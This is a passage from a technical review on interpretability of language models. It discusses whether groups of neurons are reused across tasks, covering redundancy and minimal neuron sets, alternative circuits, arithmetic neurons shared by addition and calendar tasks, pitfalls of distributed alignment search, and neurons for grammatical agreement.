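Effects are additive when changing a set of neurons has the same effect as the sum of changing each member alone. For two neurons, the departure from additivity is the pairwise interaction:

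$$I(i,j) = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\})$$

The two invented models from the discussion of necessity show what the sign of the interaction means. In the model that needs both groups, removing either one or both lowers the margin by the full 3, so the interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3. In the model that needs only one of them, removing one group has no effect and removing both lowers the margin by 3, so the interaction is +3. Under removal, parts that can substitute for each other therefore have a positive interaction. Under patching, the sign reverses, because if new values in either part are enough to flip the answer, each part has the full effect alone. Pairwise interactions can also miss redundancy. For the four plural neurons, all six are zero, since it takes three removals to have any effect.

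Disjoint minimal sets can exist even without redundancy. Suppose patching any one of twelve neurons lowers the margin by 1, and the effects add exactly. If the criterion is a drop of at least 6, any six neurons form a minimal set, so there are 924 minimal sets and 462 disjoint pairs. If the criterion is a drop of at least 7, there are 792 minimal sets but no disjoint pairs, because two disjoint sets of seven would need fourteen neurons. Yavuz's capital neurons, whose effects were almost perfectly additive, were close to this boundary. With half the full group's effect as the criterion, he counted between 15 and 306 minimal sets per question and found disjoint pairs for eight of the ten questions.

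### The Lion King neurons

In the October 2026 essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

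Yavuz describes an example from the essay in which Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. Goodfire used an attribution graph, a map of which units contribute to which others, to find a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. With these neurons removed, the model answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

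The random control shows that the 18 neurons matter for this riddle, but not whether ten of them would have been enough or whether other neurons could have produced the same change. Yavuz adds that the public write-up does not explain how Goodfire chose the number 18 or how it removed the neurons.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz looked for the same kind of shift in three smaller models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. He wrote 20 two-step questions, each with an intermediate answer that he calls the bridge. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to get to Simba and then to Scar. Other questions ask for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, or the language of the country whose capital is Madrid.

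The models recalled almost all the single facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly as first worded. When they were wrong, they typically gave the bridge, or intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. "Simba" is therefore a less surprising answer than it looks, since small models make this kind of mistake without any intervention. Yavuz kept the questions on which a model got both steps and the combination right, with a margin of at least 1 between the first token of the answer and the first token of the bridge.

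For each question, he copied activations from the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the combined question, at the last token only. He picked twelve neurons as he did for the capital questions, but ranked them by the effect of patching instead of zeroing, and then patched all 4,096 subsets. An answer counts as flipped if the margin favours the bridge. In the table, effects are median drops in the margin as a share of the original margin, so a value above 1 means a flip.

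| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all twelve neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Model's written answer starts with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching twelve random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset, range (median) | 1–6 (4) | 1–8 (2) | 1–7 (2) |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
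| Effect of the group on its own question | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect with activations from another two-step question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Effect of the group on other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7. Patching a second group, which Yavuz selected by the effect of zeroing, lowered the answer's logit more (5.4) and raised the bridge's less (2.7). The written answers are less clear-cut than the counts. Asked in which country the Beatles' home city lies, the patched Qwen model wrote "Liverpool, England", which starts with the bridge and then gives the right answer.

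Some of the effect does not depend on the matching bridge. When the activations came from another two-step question, such as the one about Madrid, the margin still fell by about half as much as with the matching source. The intervals around these figures are wide (0.02 to 1.40 for Qwen). Yavuz therefore does not claim that the neurons encode only the bridge. His capital neurons, by contrast, barely reacted to activations from other questions.

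No question needed all twelve neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 8 of the 28 flipped cases, a single neuron was enough. The effect grew smoothly, with no threshold, as Yavuz patched more neurons.

Disjoint alternatives were most common where the model was least sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 flipped cases with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz calls this exploratory, because he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results and because the models differ in which questions they answer confidently. Such a link is expected, because an answer flips only when the change exceeds its margin. If a group can move the margin by 6 and each half can move it by 3, either half can flip an answer with a margin of 2 but not one with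 a margin of 5.

Thresholds do not explain all of these results, though. On the seven questions that all three models could answer, the Gemma groups had a median effect of 1.80, and five of the seven questions had disjoint flipping subsets, so at least two of those five had a full-group effect of 1.80 or less. Two separate subsets that each flip the answer have effects above 1 each, so their sum is above 2 and exceeds the whole group's effect. Either some of these neurons partly duplicate each other, or some members of the group push the other way.

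The fit to an additive model suggests the same partial duplication. The sum of single-neuron effects accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the variation between subsets, but with slopes of 0.78 to 0.83, so neurons typically had a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. Yavuz found few individual pairs that interacted: 4 of 726 in Qwen, 7 of 726 in Llama and 11 of 660 in Gemma. However, his threshold for an interaction was at least three times the numerical noise, which reached 0.5 logits in these runs, so it could miss many small interactions. For example, if the single effects in a hypothetical group of 12 neurons summed to 10 but the whole group moved the margin by only 8, the average interaction across its 66 pairs would need to be only −0.03.

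The groups transferred well to new wordings of the same question. The ranking of all subsets by effect correlated at 0.97 or 0.98 with the original ranking. This measure is lenient because larger subsets tend to rank above smaller ones whenever the neurons have an effect. The reworded questions also probably still name the film or the monument, so the result does not show whether the neurons are tied to the concept or to the word. On other questions the same neurons had little effect, even with activations from the matching first step, so they do not handle two-step questions in general. Yavuz did not test whether the neurons for France in the Eiffel Tower question would also have an effect on a differently worded question about France, which is the case that matters most for reuse.

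The study is a pilot, with at most 11 questions per model. Its minimal sets are minimal only among the twelve candidate neurons. These were chosen mostly for their individual effects, so they may leave out neurons that matter only together, as the four plural neurons do.

### Many circuits for one task

Exhaustive search over a whole model is possible only for very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ICLR 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that reproduced the function perfectly. They also counted an average of 536 consistent interpretations per sub-network, since XOR can be read in different ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

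The median count of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as layer width increased from two to five neurons, and no network had exactly one such circuit. Training the same network on up to four logic functions at once reduced the count, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models, which perform many tasks, might therefore have fewer alternative circuits than these toy networks, but the experiment tested at most six functions.

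These counts also include non-minimal circuits, because a working circuit will often still work with a superfluous connection added, and the enlarged circuit counts separately. The four plural neurons have eleven sufficient sets, of which six are minimal. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the sparsest circuit, but found that sparsity could not identify a unique one.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, an ICML paper, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in pre-trained GPT-2. Their units are connections between attention heads and MLPs, not neurons. In their main task, the model completes sentences such as one in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk, and it succeeds if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. They train a mask that selects which connections to keep as the circuit, and set all the others to zero. The training rewards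 circuits that are small and perform the task, and whose removal makes the rest of the model fail at it. To find a second circuit, they train again with an added penalty that grows with the probability that the mask keeps connections from the first. The two circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both had perfect accuracy. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all the connections in the two circuits combined. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, but the densities they report imply about 32,500 connections in total, so two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46, roughly half as many.

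The two circuits do not act as backups for each other, either. When the researchers removed one circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, roughly the level of guessing, even though more than 90 per cent of the other circuit was still in place. The connections shared by both circuits may be essential, or the connections outside both may favour the wrong name. The search also made this result more likely, because it rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task.

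Across twenty circuits for the same task, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Twenty random selections of this size would share no connections, and those 11 alone kept accuracy above 90 per cent. This suggests a common core, although Chen and colleagues take the shrinking overlap as evidence against one. Three of the 11, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output, reached 86.7 per cent alone. In the otherwise intact model, removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent. Removing the first two together lowered accuracy by 68.7 percentage points, which is 68.5 points more than the sum of their separate effects (0.1 points each). The effects of Yavuz's neurons, by contrast, were nearly additive.

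When the researchers removed all three connections from the existing circuits, average accuracy fell to 52 per cent. A new search that excluded these connections found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80 per cent. The researchers could still find good circuits without them by searching separately for each order of the names ("John and Mary" or "Mary and John"). Chen and colleagues conclude that the core is not indispensable. But the result also supports a claim of reuse, because the three connections may be what the two kinds of sentence have in common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, arguing that averaging attribution over examples that a model solves in different ways mixes several mechanisms into one circuit.

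The number of alternative circuits depends heavily on what a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used a different search method and compared circuits from repeated runs under two objectives. When a circuit only had to get the name right, the least similar pair had an overlap of 6 per cent. When it had to match the model's whole next-token distribution, measured by KL divergence, that figure was 34 per cent. Getting the name right is easy because very different sums can have the same sign. If four connections add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the margin, the first and last together add as much as the middle two. Chen and colleagues base their theoretical argument on such coincidences, which become more common as the number of possible subsets grows.

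They also contrast their circuits with self-repair, in which a backup becomes active only after an ablation, and argue that the alternative circuits are already at work in the intact model. Their experiments are better evidence that these circuits exist than that the intact model uses them. Each circuit did the task with about 96 per cent of the connections set to zero, which never happens in normal operation, so the result does not establish how much each circuit normally contributes.

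### One unit or several

Redundancy can count against the idea that a neuron group is a causal unit. If two halves of a group can each flip the answer, the full list is not special, and a different cut-off or search would have produced another one. Yavuz therefore treats the sentence "removing these 18 neurons changes the answer" as proof that a sufficient intervention exists, not as a description of the mechanism the model needs. The effect also grows smoothly with group size, which supports his view because it leaves no natural place to draw the group's boundary.

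But a unit can also survive the loss of members. The four plural neurons can reasonably be called a unit because they all signal the same thing, later layers need only two of them, with no particular pair required, and the spare ones protect the signal against noise. On this reading, a low recurrence of individual neurons, like the one Li and Subramani found between examples of the same task, need not rule out reuse, since different inputs might use different parts of one redundant group.

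This second reading can be used to explain away almost any failure to find the same neurons twice, but it makes a testable prediction. If two disjoint subsets belong to one unit, patching either should change the answer to the same new value, on differently worded inputs as well as the original, and both patches should fail on inputs that lack the concept. If only one subset transfers to the new wordings, the two are separate mechanisms that happen to agree on the original input. Yavuz's disjoint subsets have not been tested this way. He identified them by the margin on one wording and did not check what the model then writes.

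Méloux and colleagues point out that the choice between explanations may not matter if the aim is only to predict or control the model's behaviour. Someone who wants to switch an answer from Scar to Simba can use any subset of neurons that works. Showing that neurons are reused requires more, because the claim is about which neurons the model relies on across inputs, and a subset that works on one question may be the wrong one on the next.

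## Arithmetic: the same neurons for numbers, months and weekdays

Arithmetic allows a more direct test of reuse than most topics, because two problems can require the same computation without sharing words or answers. "What month is five months after October?" and "7+8=" both lead to a sum of 15, since October is the tenth month, but the answers are "March" and "15". If the same neurons matter for both problems, a shared word or answer token can't be the reason.

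*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Goodfire and several universities, covers four tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. One was adding two numbers from 1 to 100. The others asked for the month, weekday or hour that comes a given number of steps after a starting point, up to two full cycles later. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the model adds the numbers and then turns the sum into a month. It might instead have rotated around a circle, since earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays as points on one.

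The model answered every question about months correctly when the sum was at most 12. It got 68 per cent right for sums from 13 to 24 and 31 per cent for sums above 24. If the model rotated around a circle of months, passing December should be no harder than passing June, so these errors suggest that it uses another method.

### Learning which part of the activations holds a value

The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), to find where the model combines the month with the offset. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. DAS learns a small subspace of the residual stream and swaps only the part of the activation in that subspace between two inputs,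 rather than the whole activation. The search starts from a hypothesis about the variables the model uses, such as the starting month, the offset and the resulting month.

1. Take an original prompt, "two months after April", and a source prompt, "six months after October".
2. Work out the answer if one variable took its source value. With the starting month exchanged, the question becomes two months after October, so the answer should be December.
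3. Exchange only the part of the stream that lies in the subspace.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent until the model gives the predicted answers. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure how often the prediction comes true on new pairs. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the columns of the matrix $R$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the exchange is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

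where $h_o$ and $h_c$ are the stream vectors of the original and source prompts. $R^\top h_c$ is a list of $k$ weighted sums, and everything outside the subspace keeps its original value.

Feucht and colleagues trained a separate subspace of at most 16 directions for each task and variable at the last token of the prompt. They used 3,584 pairs for training and 512 for testing, all from prompts the model answered correctly. Just before the layer 18 MLP, they could exchange the starting point and the offset separately with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy in the three calendar and clock tasks. After this MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, but they could now exchange the result with 85 per cent accuracy for months and 94 to 98 per cent for the other tasks. The layer 18 MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. In plain addition, the two summands were harder to exchange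 separately even before this MLP, where accuracy was only 62 and 64 per cent.

### Five months after October

October is the tenth month, so adding five months in base 10 gives 5 + 10 = 15, and subtracting 12 gives 3, which is March. To test whether the model represents 15 or March after layer 18, Feucht and colleagues patched between tasks, using the directions from both tasks' result subspaces. If the model represents 15, patching from the October question into any addition prompt should produce "15".

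Patching from months questions into addition prompts produced the expected sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 115 for 15. It never produced a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers. On months questions the model normally gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching still produced the correct sum (30) 63 per cent of the time, so the model often adds correctly but fails to convert the sum to the right month. In the other direction, patching sums from addition prompts produced the predicted month, day or hour at least 40 per cent of the time. For months, it did so about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention.

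The model represents the sum as a set of angles, each with its own period. With period $T$, a sum $n$ has the angle $2\pi n/T$, so sums that differ by $T$ have the same angle. Earlier studies found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in how models represent numbers. The table shows what we can infer from the angles for 15, given that the largest possible sum in the months task is 12 + 24 = 36.

| Period | Angle for 15 | Months sums with the same angle |
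|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | all odd sums |
| 5 | 0° | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 |
| 10 | 180° | 5, 15, 25, 35 |
| 20 | 270° | 15, 35 |
| 50 | 108° | 15 |

Periods 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit, which leaves May, March, January and November as possible answers. The longer periods single out 15. A code with a period of 12 would give 15 the same angle as 3.

To test whether these angles affect the model's answers, the researchers trained linear probes to read the angles from activations on addition prompts. They then used the probes' directions to set the angles to those of another sum during calendar and clock questions. On average, the answers moved to the month, day or hour for the new sum, but this required a strength factor of 10 and largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January".

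Weekdays fit the account less well. If Monday is 1, the sum for "three days after Friday" is 8, but patching from that prompt into an addition prompt tends to produce 12, as if Monday were 5. In the steering experiment, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for either result. They also did not study how later layers turn 15 into March.

### How far the four sets of neurons coincide

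To get from subspaces to neurons, the researchers looked at what each neuron in layer 18 writes. For neuron $j$ with output vector $v_j$, the write score is the share of the vector's length that lies in a task's result subspace:

$$\omega_j = \frac{\lVert R^\top v_j\rVert}{\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

A random vector would score about 0.06 for a subspace of 16 directions in this model. Feucht and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.4, a cut-off they chose by eye from the addition scores.

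| Task | Neurons above 0.4 | Of these, also in the addition set |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 28 |
| Hours | 26 | 25 |
| Months | 16 | 16 |
| Weekdays | 15 | 15 |

The sets are nested. Months and weekdays use just over half of the addition neurons, and the rest all have longer periods. The two neurons with a period of 100 pass the cut-off only for addition, the one task with sums above 100. This makes sense if the neurons compute sums, because tasks with small sums have little use for long periods. But the cut-off is also stricter for months and weekdays, because their subspaces have 8 directions instead of 16 and so can contain less of a neuron's output vector. The scores correlate at 0.70 or more between every pair of tasks. They depend on the weights and the subspace, so a neuron cannot get onto the lists merely by being active on every prompt, which removes one common cause of chance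 overlap.

The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls with the sum at one of the six periods, and the neuron writes along the directions for that period. The two readings in the gated MLP help to combine the two inputs. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the offset. For example, one neuron with period 5 has a strong first reading when the hour is a multiple of five and a strong second reading when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. It responds to six hours after 15:00, where the sum, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. No neuron computes the sum alone, but the vectors written by neurons with the same period add up to one at roughly the right angle.

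### Removing the 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues set all 28 neurons to zero. In a separate test, they set all the remaining neurons in layer 18 to zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with offsets limited to one cycle.

| Task | Intact | 28 neurons zeroed | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
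| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons make up only 0.2 per cent of the layer but account for most of what its MLP contributes to these tasks. They are sufficient only within this layer, since the researchers left attention and the other 31 MLPs intact. Zeroing the neurons also lowered accuracy on all six reworded prompts the researchers tried. On a question about the time of a flight, however, keeping only the 28 neurons lowered accuracy from 39 to 20 per cent, about as much as zeroing them did (23 per cent), so other neurons in the layer also matter for that wording.

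The ablation results have no random control, and zeroing neurons cannot show whether they carry a value or only support the answer. In a more informative experiment, the researchers zeroed only two of the neurons, which have period 2 and distinguish odd sums from even ones. Probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, which general damage would not be expected to cause.

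The patches between tasks are more direct evidence that the content is shared, but they replaced part of the residual stream, which also includes output from earlier layers. Copying only the 28 neurons' activations from "7+8=" into a months question, and checking whether the model answers "March", would test whether the neurons themselves are reused.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) doubt that language models have an orderly addition mechanism. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (ICLR 2025), they argue that models instead combine many simple rules, each of which slightly raises the logits of some plausible answers. Their main experiments tested Llama 3 8B on the four basic operations.

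They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on a random other problem and ranked the neurons by the effect. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, reproduced most of the model's behaviour when the other neurons in the middle and late MLPs were mean-ablated. They then compared each important neuron's activations with a list of patterns, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180", and matched 91 per cent of the neurons to at least one. Zeroing all the neurons matched to one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and usually lowered accuracy less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further partly because each problem also fits several other patterns.

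The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds when the sum leaves a particular remainder on division by 5 is both a heuristic in this sense and one of the period-5 neurons. They differ over how the neurons combine. Nikankin and colleagues see an unordered collection, and regard periodic features as only part of it. Feucht and colleagues find that neurons with the same period work together to produce an angle that is right for sums in general, which is closer to an algorithm. Their results don't rule out a role for other neurons, though, because with only the 28 intact in layer 18, most of the new addition errors were on problems with two large numbers.

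### Symbols, code and word problems

In the preprint *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the heuristic neurons stay the same when the problem's form changes. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems for three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each format and operation, they took 100 problems the model solved and ranked neurons at the final token, first by a gradient estimate and then by actual patching. They considered only the later layers (from layer 16 in the 8-billion-parameter model) because a probe could first read the answer there.

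Naganna and colleagues then compared the top neurons of the three formats at different list lengths. The overlap, measured as a Jaccard index across all three lists, was highest at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell for longer lists. They take this as a sign of a small shared core surrounded by neurons specific to one format. Neurons with nearly constant activations are unlikely to explain the peak, because patching from another problem would hardly change them. Neurons that promote particular answers might explain it, since all three formats end in the same number token.

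To test whether the shared neurons have a causal role, they kept the neurons common to all three top lists and mean-ablated the others in the later MLPs. With lists of 100 to 500 neurons per layer, faithfulness for addition and subtraction approached the full model's. Multiplication and division improved more gradually. Mean-ablating only the shared neurons quickly degraded the answers, while ablating equally many random neurons had little effect. The shared neurons are thus necessary, and they are sufficient within the later MLPs when attention and all earlier layers are left intact.

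Copying the shared neurons' activations from a solved problem into a failed version of it in another format corrected most errors. With about 50 neurons per layer, it corrected over 97 per cent of addition and subtraction errors. It also corrected 80 to 85 per cent of multiplication errors. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in the same neurons, not from different neurons. But both versions had the same answer, and the copying included the last layer, so the neurons may have carried only the finished answer.

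The shared neurons also do not always behave alike across formats. On average, only 31 per cent of them fell into exactly the same heuristic categories in all three formats, compared with at most about 5 per cent expected by chance. Agreement was highest for addition, at 54 per cent.

Reuse is weaker when the numbers are written as words. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared "44 + 22 =" with the same sum written in words in English, Spanish and Italian in 13 models. For each format, they selected the top 1 per cent of MLP neurons by attribution and measured their overlap with those selected for digits.

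| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digits (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87% | |
| English words | 36% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 18% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 7% | 0.069 |

Two random lists of this size would have an index of about 0.005, so even the Italian overlap is far above random. But an index of 0.145 means that only about a quarter of the neurons on one list are on the other. Models with more overlap were better at English and Spanish problems, and a given model was more often correct on problems where it relied more on the digit neurons. This link with accuracy may explain part of the contrast with Naganna and colleagues, who chose neurons only from problems the model had solved. de Varda and colleagues stress that one cannot tell from shared neurons which computation they perform.

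### Effects the model does not normally produce

DAS selects whatever subspace changes the output as predicted, and that subspace may work through a path the model does not use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen. Suppose neuron 1 is 1 on one kind of input and −1 on the other but does not affect later layers, while neuron 2 does affect them but is always 0. Copying both activations from a source input (−1, 0) into an original input (1, 0) leaves neuron 2 at 0, so the output stays the same. But replacing only the component along the direction that weights both neurons equally gives (0, −1). Neuron 2 is now −1, a value it never normally takes, so the output changes.

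In the preprint *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that such excess effects are common. They compared one-dimensional DAS with copying the whole residual-stream state at the same place, on 78 tasks in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of those effects were small. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole state moves the margin by 3 and a learned part moves it by 5, the rest must move it back by about 2. DAS finds such parts because its usual training objective rewards a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared.

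Feucht and colleagues used the usual objective, so their accuracies may overstate how cleanly the model separates month from offset. The main result is less vulnerable to this problem. Copying the whole state also places the result at the last token from about layer 18. The subspaces were trained on one task at a time, so the training never rewarded "7+8=" for producing "March". Zeroing neurons involves no learned directions, although the DAS subspace did determine which neurons to zero. Some of the 28 neurons might therefore write in directions that later layers hardly use, and zeroing the whole group would not reveal them.

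### Addition or quantity

All four of Feucht's tasks are addition problems, so the neurons might be specific to addition rather than represent a concept. They do not represent months, since they respond in much the same way to months, hours and plain numbers. The best candidate for a concept is the sum, which can take different values and be expressed in different words, and patching it determines the answer. But a group that represents quantity in general should also work for "20−5=", or for the number of months between July and September. Feucht and colleagues did not test subtraction or distances.

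Evidence from other studies is mixed. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each of the four operations were unique to it, so a substantial part is shared, but no single group serves all arithmetic. In *Beyond the Readout*, a preprint on Google's Gemma 4 12B, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) learned DAS subspaces for addition and subtraction from problems given as text or images. When a subspace learned on one operation was applied to the other with the same input type, it had on average 77 per cent of the effect of that operation's own subspace. This suggests that a result such as 52 has a similar representation whether it comes from 17 + 35 or 91 − 39.

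Between text and images, the same operation's subspace recovered only 53 per cent. A rotation and a change of scale raised this to 91 per cent, so the model arranges numbers similarly for both kinds of input, but along different directions. A neuron writes along the same vector on every input, so the model must produce the rotated arrangement with other neurons or with the same ones in different proportions. The periodic code may not be universal either. The most periodic directions recovered 84 per cent of the full subspace's effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23 per cent in Gemma 4 12B.

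## Reuse in grammar, named entities, languages and personality traits

In the arithmetic experiments, researchers could write the sum from one kind of question into another and predict the model's exact answer. Few other concepts allow such a precise test. Researchers studying reuse in grammar, named entities, languages and personality traits mostly compare lists of neurons, and their interventions usually test only some of the four claims that reuse involves.

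### Types of grammatical agreement

In English, a verb agrees with its subject ("the keys are"), a determiner with its noun ("these keys"), and a reflexive pronoun with the word it refers to ("the queen admired herself"). In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) investigated whether language models use the same units for all three kinds of agreement. Their units are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, so one unit may combine the output of many neurons and attention heads.

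Researchers tested seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not. BLiMP covers 67 constructions with 1,000 pairs each. For each construction, the researchers recorded how far each unit's activation was from zero at the last token and kept the 1 per cent of units for which this distance differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

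When the researchers split a construction's sentence pairs in half, the lists of units from the two halves overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent. When they used only correct sentences and labelled half of them "faulty", the overlap was about 1 per cent, as expected for random lists. The units recruited for a given construction are therefore consistent across its sentence pairs.

Different constructions shared fewer units. Two constructions that tested the same type of agreement had an average overlap of 69 per cent for determiners and nouns, 40 per cent for subjects and verbs, and 23 per cent for reflexives. Constructions that tested different types of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent, while an agreement construction and one from another part of grammar shared 6 to 8 per cent.

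Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the agreement units also respond to other oddities by replacing a noun or verb in correct sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but leaves the grammar intact. The units that best separated the altered sentences from the originals overlapped by 13 per cent with the agreement units. The researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. But 13 per cent is closer to the overlap between different types of agreement than to the overlap between unrelated constructions, so some of the shared units may respond to any word that does not fit.

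The selection rule compares correct sentences with faulty ones, not singular with plural. A unit that responds equally to the errors "these key" and "this keys" would score well, although its activation doesn't indicate number. The constructions may therefore share an operation, checking for agreement, rather than the concept of grammatical number.

To test causation, the researchers set a construction's units to zero and measured how often the model still gave the correct sentence a higher probability, using sentence pairs they had not used to select the units. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model to 20.9 in Gemma 3 4B. The difference from random units was smaller with other methods. Replacing activations with an average instead of zero reduced accuracy by 7.9 points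 for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones. Setting 5 per cent of units to zero reduced it by 15.2 and 12.7 points respectively.

These results show that grammatical constructions recruit particular groups of units and that, in some models, ablating a group affects how the model handles its construction. The only evidence for reuse is that the groups overlap, because the ablations tested each group only on the construction it came from. For example, nobody removed the subject-verb units and then tested determiners. Kryvosheieva and colleagues say the importance of the shared units still needs causal tests.

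In Gemma, agreement constructions in English and Russian shared 10 per cent of their units, and those in English and Chinese shared 2.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement. In the wider set of 90 languages, Czech and Serbo-Croatian had the largest overlap, at 72 per cent, while some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton, had none. Related languages also share words and endings, so the trend may not be due to shared grammar alone.

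### From related tasks to domains

Han and colleagues tested neurons on tasks other than the one used to choose them, in a cross-ablation matrix of 46 tasks and 2,070 task pairs. Averaged over their six models, the accuracy losses by domain, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Domain of the neurons | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
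| Language | 8 | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The language result is the most selective, but five of the eight language tasks concern agreement, and a sixth asks for the singular or plural of invented words. Neurons for agreement or number could therefore produce most of the 20.4 points without any general group of language neurons. This would fit the overlap that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found between types of agreement. Six of the eight tasks also come from the same collection, BLiMP.

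Comparing different replacement values gives some evidence about what the neurons represent. The main experiment used values from an input with a different answer, but for Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried average values and zeros. Replacing language neurons in these ways lowered scores on other language tasks by 6.2 and 8.5 points, compared with 19.6 in the main experiment. For physical reasoning, the drops were 1.8 and 3.7 points, compared with 14.9. Yavuz's capital neurons showed the opposite pattern: zeroing them had a large effect, while using another question's values had almost none. So Han's neurons carry something that depends on the answer, even on tasks that weren't used to choose them.

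This supports recruitment, effect and some content, but it is less clear what the tasks reuse. A subject-verb task and a determiner task can share the value "singular", but a task about whether objects float and one about whether they bounce have no common value. The neurons for those two tasks may instead help the model choose between the two labels in the shared template. After controlling for sentence similarity between prompts, Han and colleagues still found more overlap within domains, but the association was about a third as strong as when they controlled only for vocabulary.

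The separation between domains also depends on group size. With the top 0.1 per cent of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the average loss was 18.3 points within a domain and about 2 outside it. With the top 5 per cent, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points. The claim that domains use separate groups therefore holds for the highest-ranked neurons but weakens as the groups grow.

### One neuron for one name

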